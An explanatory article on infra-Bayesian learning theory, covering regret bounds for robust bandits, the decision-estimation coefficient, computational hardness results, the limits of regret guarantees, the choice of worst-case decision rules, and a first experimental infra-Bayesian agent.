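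For robust bandits with K actions, ordinary adversarial bandit algorithms achieve regret of Õ(√(KT)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. One of them, Exp3, chooses actions at random and so needs a source of randomness that nature cannot predict. Its regret is measured against the best fixed action in hindsight. Under a true model M, some action has an expected reward of at least V_M in every round, so the best fixed action earns at least T·V_M in expectation. The bound is useless when K is very large or infinite, so the class then needs some other structure.

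### Infinitely many actions

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved the original √T-type bound for classes with a linear structure. One example in the thesis is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips are unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema can vary with the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves, and the city assigns no probabilities to it. Each hypothesis specifies the two constants but not the split.

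An ordinary stochastic bandit requires a fixed distribution of traffic for each setting of the lights. A standard adversarial bandit with infinitely many actions requires the reward to depend on the settings in some regular way, but drivers may change their habits abruptly when a red light becomes slightly longer. Kosoy requires only that the credal sets depend on the settings in a regular way.

The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome allows it to rule out a substantial part of the set. If the rewards turn out as high as the hypothesis guarantees, the agent has no regret, and if they don't, it has learned something. The regret is

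Õ( R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √T / σ ),

plus a term that grows only logarithmically with T. Here D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and D_W is the number of independent linear equations that each hypothesis imposes on the average outcome. R works like a condition number, and is large if some hypotheses or actions make the equations much more sensitive than others do. The number σ, between 0 and 1, describes the angle at which the solutions of the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. If they barely graze its edge, σ is close to 0, and a small error in the equations can greatly change which outcomes are possible.

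Kosoy also proved lower bounds showing that any bound of this kind must depend on D_Z, R and σ. The lower bound for σ also limits how fast an agent can learn with hypotheses made of inequalities, such as "the average outcome lies on this side of a plane". In one family, where the actions are the points of a sphere in D-dimensional space, regret must grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 0.8 for D = 11 and approaches 1 as D grows, so learning becomes extremely slow in high dimensions. The two-law bandit above also uses inequalities, but it has only two actions.

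Regret can grow as slowly as ln T if there is a positive gap between hypotheses. Roughly, this means that whenever the best action under one hypothesis is a mistake under another that guarantees no more reward, the two hypotheses predict clearly different average outcomes for that action. Playing the action then reveals the mistake. The two-law bandit has no such gap because its ranges overlap.

### When is a power-law rate possible?

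Appel and Kosoy drop the linear structure and ask which classes allow regret of order T^p, for some p below 1, uniformly over all models in the class. This requirement is stronger than the earlier definition of learnability, which lets each law have its own rate. Their answer depends on the decision-estimation coefficient, which they adapted from Dylan Foster and colleagues' work on classical models.

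An agent should always be either earning a good reward or gaining information. In the two-law bandit, suppose the agent estimates that a and b each give a loss of 1 with probability 0.55. If it plays only b, its results are consistent with Λ1, yet it loses 0.05 more per round than the best policy under Λ1 would. If it plays both actions equally often, it still loses too much for a while, but the results conflict with Λ1 on a and with Λ2 on b, so it collects evidence that its estimate is wrong.

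The coefficient measures how much an agent can lose per round while gaining very little information:

dec(ε) = max over M̄, min over p, max over w of E[V_M − f(M̄, a)], subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

M̄ is the agent's current estimate, and f(M̄, a) is the worst-case expected reward of action a under that estimate. The agent chooses p, a probability distribution over actions. The weights w on the models M in the class add up to at most 1, and the expectations are over a drawn from p and M weighted by w. D(M̄(a) → M(a)) is the largest Hellinger distance from any distribution in M̄(a) to the nearest one in M(a), so it is zero if M(a) contains every distribution in M̄(a). Hellinger distance reflects how hard it is to distinguish two distributions using samples.

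An algorithm called Estimations to Decisions computes a new estimate each round and draws its action from the p that minimises this loss. With ε = √(β/T), its regret is at most

2T·dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

Here β bounds the estimates' total squared distance from the true model, α bounds the total amount by which they overstate the reward, and δ is the probability that either bound fails. The algorithm needs both bounds because an estimate can agree with a true model and still be too optimistic. For example, if a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an action that actually yields 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the model but overstates the reward.

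If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and estimates exist for which α and β grow at most as fast as T^c for some c < 1, the class has a power-law rate. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm achieves a power-law rate. For finite classes with finitely many outcomes, Appel and Kosoy construct suitable estimates from a simulated prediction market with one bettor for each model and another who profits from estimates that are too optimistic. The best exponent is known less precisely. If dec(ε) is proportional to √ε, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound is about T^(1/2).

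For linear classes, the method reduces the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from D_Z² to D_Z. It also applies to episodic problems, in which the agent returns to the same starting state after H steps. Each episode then counts as one round of a bandit, and the "action" is the policy for the whole episode. A trap can spoil only one episode. With S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is

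Õ( H·√(S³AT) ).

The bound assumes that nature can behave so that the expected reward over the rest of an episode never exceeds 1. The best earlier bound, without this assumption, was Õ(H²·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)), and Appel and Kosoy attribute one of its factors of H to the missing assumption. If we remove that factor and ignore logarithms and constants, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes, so the improvement matters mainly for very long runs.

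### Can a computer find these policies?

The algorithms behind these bounds may need few rounds but an impractical amount of computation in each one. Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their method for episodic problems is not computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave an efficient algorithm for a special case of the linear setting. In this case, the actions and the outcomes each form a Euclidean ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. As before, the set of solutions must not be close to being tangent to the ball of outcomes. Their learner has regret Õ(√T) and runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem's description. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, where a matching lower bound was already known.

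Kosoy and Pathak first describe a simpler learner that repeats each action for a block of n rounds. It keeps an ellipsoidal region of the combinations of actions and average outcomes that it treats as possible. It picks the action with the highest worst-case reward within this region, and enlarges the region if the block's average outcome falls outside it. This can happen only about log n times, and each such block adds at most about n to the regret. In the other blocks, chance errors in the average add about 1/√n per round. The total regret over T rounds is about n + T/√n, which is smallest, at about T^(2/3), when n = T^(2/3).

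The faster learner checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as the outcomes deviate enough. A surprising block then adds about √T to the regret instead of n. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement using the authors' notes and earlier results. In both versions, the learner chooses an action by maximising a worst-case reward, which is a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak convert this into a single maximisation with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, whatever the dimension. A known algorithm can solve it approximately in polynomial time.

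Three small changes to the setting each make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The outcomes can form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, the actions can form a general polytope, or the equations can also contain products of the action and the outcome with the unknown parameters. The simplex result is the most discouraging, because the probability distributions over any finite set of outcomes form a simplex. In all three cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which this planning problem is easy but learning is still computationally hard.

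## What does low regret guarantee when no hypothesis fully describes the world?

An environment obeys a law if, for every policy, the distribution it produces over destinies lies in the credal set that the law assigns to that policy. Suppose the true environment μ obeys a law Λ. The agent's expected loss in μ cannot exceed its worst-case expected loss under Λ, because μ is one of the cases that the maximum covers. The worst-case loss is the smallest that any policy can achieve plus the agent's regret, so

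E[L_γ | π_γ, μ] ≤ min over π′ of E_Λ(π′)[L_γ] + Reg(π_γ, Λ, L_γ).

If the policies π_γ learn a class that contains Λ, the last term tends to zero as γ tends to 1. A patient agent's loss is therefore at most slightly higher than the best loss that an agent who knew Λ could guarantee. This holds even if no hypothesis in the class, including Λ, describes μ completely.

An environment may obey several laws at once. The inequality holds for each of them, so the agent can rely on the most favourable one. Appel and Kosoy point out that, over a fixed number of rounds, an algorithm with low regret on every model earns on average at least about as much as the most optimistic true model guarantees. It therefore benefits when nature is not hostile.

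Suppose again that an agent guesses bits and loses 1 for each wrong guess. A law that fixes every second bit at 0 has a benchmark of about 1/2, and one that fixes three bits in every four has a benchmark of about 1/4. If both laws are true and in the class, the agent's loss tends to at most about 1/4, even if the remaining bits are uncomputable. The guarantee does not combine laws, though. Suppose one law in the class says that every second bit is 0 and another that every third bit is 0, but no law in the class combines the two. If both are true, only a third of the bits are free, but the guaranteed loss is still 1/2, the lower of the two benchmarks.

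If the environment obeys no law in the class, the regret guarantee does not apply. Adding a law that permits every environment ensures that the guarantee always applies, but the benchmark for that law is usually the largest possible loss. The guarantee's practical value therefore depends on how closely the laws that the environment obeys describe it.

### Regular sequences that a learner mishandles

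Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* compares the classical and infra-Bayesian guarantees using an agent with two actions, X and Y. X has loss 0 and Y has loss 1 whatever the agent observes, so it should always choose X. The agent's hypotheses are all classical bandits with observations 0 and 1. One possible policy chooses Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, … and switches permanently to X when the pattern first breaks.

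In a bandit, each observation after Y is an independent draw, so the pattern soon breaks. The expected number of steps with Y is below 2.2 in every bandit, so the regret is below 2.2(1−γ) and the policy learns the class. But in an environment that does alternate, the policy chooses Y forever and incurs the largest possible loss. A little noise in the alternation would not prevent this kind of failure, because a variant of the policy that tolerates occasional breaks in the pattern also has vanishing regret.

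Widening the class to all communicating environments with finitely many hidden states removes this fault, because two hidden states are enough to describe alternation. A policy that learns this class may still choose Y on the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4 or 9) and a 0 elsewhere, because every hypothesis in the class makes a long stretch of it extremely unlikely. A simple rule generates this sequence, so a real environment might well produce it. Matolcsi stresses that the danger does not depend on a chance match with a random string.

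The best policy under a prior has fewer such faults. Suppose the agent's actions never affect the observations in any environment in the class, and at least one environment gives every finite sequence positive probability. Then the best policy never chooses Y, because replacing Y with X after any history would lower its expected loss.

This protection can fail if some hypotheses let actions influence observations. In another of Matolcsi's examples, each observation of 1 adds 10 to the agent's loss, and the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent chooses Y until step 1,000, it will then see 1,000 zeros. The promise is false, and a new one about step 10,000 follows. The agent keeps complying if its prior favours hypotheses in which such promises are true. If it gives the current promise a probability of 1/2, accepting a loss of 1 at step t to avoid a loss of 10 at step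 10t is worthwhile as long as 5γ^(9t) > 1. For γ close to 1, the steps that satisfy this carry about 16 percent of the total weight, so the loss from complying does not vanish. The class is learnable and contains no traps, but the environment with the false promises lies outside it.

That prior is contrived, and a more natural one may not have this problem. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction. This method starts from a prior over all computable sequences that favours simpler ones. If every even bit is 0, it eventually predicts the even bits correctly, whatever the odd bits are. The 2011 paper left open whether Solomonoff induction also learns the right probability when each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8.

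### What a partial law adds

Robust bandits alone do not remove the first fault. If the agent still loses 10 for each 1, and each law confines the probability of a 1 to some interval whichever action the agent takes, then the policy that chooses Y during alternation still has regret below 2.2(1−γ) under every such law. To keep the pattern going, nature would have to produce a 0 on every second step. The agent would then lose an average of 6 per step, 5 from the observations and 1 from Y. But a law that lets nature alternate reliably also lets it produce a 1 almost every time, and the agent then loses about 10 per step.

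In an environment that alternates, this agent loses 6 per step when it could have lost 5. The guarantee still holds because the only law the environment satisfies is the one that allows every probability from 0 to 1, and the benchmark for that law is a loss of 10 per step.

A more informative law does rule out the corresponding fault on the square-free sequence. Matolcsi's law fixes the observation at 0 in every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the rest free. The free positions make up 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 of the sequence, so the best policy, always X, has a worst-case loss of about 6.67 per step. The share of 1s in the square-free sequence is 6/π² ≈ 0.61, so an agent that always chose Y on this sequence would lose about 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 per step. Since the sequence obeys the law, this loss would violate the guarantee for any policy that learns a class containing the law.

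This works only if the law is fairly detailed. If it fixed only every fourth observation, the benchmark would be 7.5, and the guarantee would permit a loss of 7.08. Under Matolcsi's law, the agent can still choose Y on every second step of the square-free sequence, for an average loss of 6.58. Adding the positions divisible by 25 lowers the benchmark to 6.4, and adding more squares brings it as close to 6.08 as we like. If the class contains all these laws, the share of steps on which a learning agent chooses Y must tend to zero, even though no hypothesis with finitely many states describes the whole sequence.

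Matolcsi considers this the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning. The class of laws would have to be small enough for the agent to handle, and its approximation of every environment the agent is likely to encounter would have to be accurate enough to rule out such faults. Nobody has shown that such a class exists. With a contrived prior over laws, an agent following an infra-Bayes optimal policy can also fall for the Morse code promises.

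### Unexplained good fortune

The same weakness affects an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but has no law about anything else. It plans for everything else to go as badly as possible. Suppose the rain then stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If these surprises are worth more than avoiding a burn, the agent does better than its worst case even if it touches the stove. Touching the stove then does not increase its worst-case loss, so low regret does not prevent it.

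Kosoy, replying to Matolcsi, gave a minimal example. The agent incurs a loss of 0 for observation p, 1 for observation q, 0 for action a and 0.1 for action b. Its only law allows every sequence of observations. One optimal policy always takes a, and another takes b on the step after each p and a otherwise. The worst case under both policies is an endless run of q, so neither has any regret, although b is always the worse action.

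Kosoy argued that touching the stove could be exploration, which every learner needs, and that early chemists may have looked equally foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already been burned many times, and that it was odd for a guarantee about stoves to fail because of the weather. Kosoy accepted that regret bounds do not rule out the behaviour, but expected natural algorithms to avoid it. Such an algorithm would follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if that policy called for it. This also requires a sensible way to choose among equally good policies, such as picking one that remains optimal when nature's choices contain a little noise.

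Kosoy then tried to formalize this by requiring the agent to converge to such a policy for the true hypothesis, but withdrew the requirement. An environment can obey both a law and a more detailed version of it, and in general no policy is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never conclusively learn that touching the stove is useless. Matolcsi seems right about what the guarantee covers, and Kosoy's expectation about natural algorithms is plausible but unproved.

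One proposed remedy is to add laws of the form "the stove always burns, and everything else causes an average loss of at most λ", for many values of λ. Moderate good fortune would then fit a law with a smaller λ. Matolcsi objects that the law must specify the period over which to take the average. If the period is a fixed number of steps, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations violates every such law.

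Averaging over the agent's whole discounted lifetime would require the law to depend on γ. But learnability holds each law fixed while γ approaches 1, so that any fixed period of exploration becomes negligible. Suppose that under some law the stove burns the agent the first 1/(2(1−γ)) times and afterwards turns things to gold. Testing this law uses about 39 percent of the total discount weight at every γ. If burns reduce reward and gold is valuable enough, no family of policies can have vanishing regret both under this law and under the law that the stove always burns.

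A law about the limiting average would not help either. The definition of a law requires the set of distributions to be closed. Any finite sequence of observations is compatible with any limiting average, so closing the set would allow every possible sequence again.

Matolcsi concludes that current guarantees for general environments are "pretty weak" but better than the classical ones. Matolcsi also doubts that theory can identify a class of laws that is both detailed enough and realistic for an agent smaller than its world. Kosoy is more hopeful, partly because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well across many domains.

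### Why use the worst case?

One reader of the original posts objected to choosing policies by their worst case, arguing that nobody plans around the possibility of having a stroke in the next few seconds. The usual reply is that the agent assumes the worst only within each law. If the class contains a true law that limits the chance of a stroke, a learning agent will do about as well as one that relied on that limit from the start.

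Suppose an opponent chooses the odd-numbered bits of a sequence and slightly favours 1. An agent whose only law doesn't constrain these bits has no reason to bet on them. If its hypothesis class also includes a law under which 1s are more common there, the agent can occasionally bet on 1 and stop if it keeps losing.

The theory's guarantee also comes from the worst case, because only the maximum loss over the environments that obey a law bounds the loss in every one of them.

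Kosoy has offered another argument, based on which decision rules permit learning. She uses rewards and considers a short stretch of the agent's life that starts at a random step, where step n has probability (1−γ)γ^n. A policy and a law together determine a credal set Θ of distributions over such stretches, and a decision rule gives Θ a score. Under the worst-case rule, the score is min E[r], the smallest expected reward under any distribution in Θ. Regret is then a difference in scores, so each rule has its own version of learnability.

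According to Kosoy, natural classes without traps are learnable under the worst-case rule, and also under any fixed mixture of the best and worst cases,

t · max E[r] + (1−t) · min E[r], with t between 0 and 1.

Such mixtures originated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, whose 1951 notes are the subject of *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Rules whose score never falls when Θ gets larger also seem to be learnable. Kosoy considers them uninteresting because they amount to assuming nature cooperates with the agent.

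The sum of two worst-case rules, min E[r1] + min E[r2], is not learnable in general. Suppose a bird values food and warmth, and its rule adds its worst-case food to its worst-case warmth. Lever 1 always gives 0.4 of each. Lever 2 gives no food. Under the first of two possible laws, lever 2 always gives a warmth of 1, and under the second, nature chooses any warmth from 0 to 1. Lever 1 scores 0.8 under both laws, while lever 2 scores 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so lever 2 is best under the first law and lever 1 is best under the second.

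To learn the first law, the bird must keep using Lever 2 as long as it gives full warmth. Under the second law nature can also give full warmth forever, so the bird's worst-case food is close to 0. Its worst-case warmth is at most 0.4, because nature could instead make Lever 2 give no warmth. The bird's score is therefore at most about 0.4, and its regret under the second law does not vanish. An ordinary worst-case rule for the total of food and warmth avoids the problem, because full warmth then compensates for the missing food in the same environment.

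Kosoy asked whether any other continuous rules are learnable, and the question appears to remain open. If none are, learnability would be a new kind of justification for the worst-case rule and its mixtures, since the classic axiomatic theories of decision do not use it. However, learnability would not favour the worst-case rule over the mixtures.

Kosoy has sketched an argument for the worst-case rule based on influence. A system that strongly affects the world should leave as little as possible to chance or to nature's choice, whereas an optimist gives up influence because it expects nature to choose well. But this argument does not lead exactly to the worst-case rule. Suppose three options confine the probability of an event to [0, 2/3], [1/3, 1] and [1/3, 2/3], respectively. An influential system might pick the third because its range is the narrowest, yet no ordinary worst-case rule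 makes it the unique best choice. Kosoy conjectures that the argument leads to averages of worst-case rules, which can have the same learnability problem as the bird's sum.

Some economists minimise the largest regret instead. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) does this for a person who must interpret signals about an unknown binary state without knowing what process generates them. The reason given is that maximising worst-case utility yields trivial results. In that model, regret under the worst processes stays positive even with infinite data. Infra-Bayesian regret can vanish because it is measured against a weaker benchmark.

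### A first implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. They began by checking that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when it has no Knightian uncertainty.

Aryal and colleagues then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on a two-armed bandit, where the probability of a reward of 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism chooses the probabilities anew at each step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Measured against the better arm at each step, its regret is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per step. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can have a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per step. This comparison depends on the prior, because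 a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues note. The infra-Bayesian agent has nothing to learn here, because its regret under the law is already zero.

In a second experiment, the agent must learn which of two arms pays more often. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more often, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward. Regret here is the total over a run, relative to a policy that knows the true world.

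| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 |

With a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agent received the catastrophic reward in 65 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. Thompson sampling, an exploration method that acts on hypotheses drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs, barely helped. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent with the right prior. That median, 39.6, equals the regret from 99 pulls of the worse arm at 0.4 each. The agent apparently learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided it in case it was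 the dangerous one.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time. Their implementation handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and small hypothesis spaces, so it does not yet test infra-Bayesian learning when actions have lasting effects.
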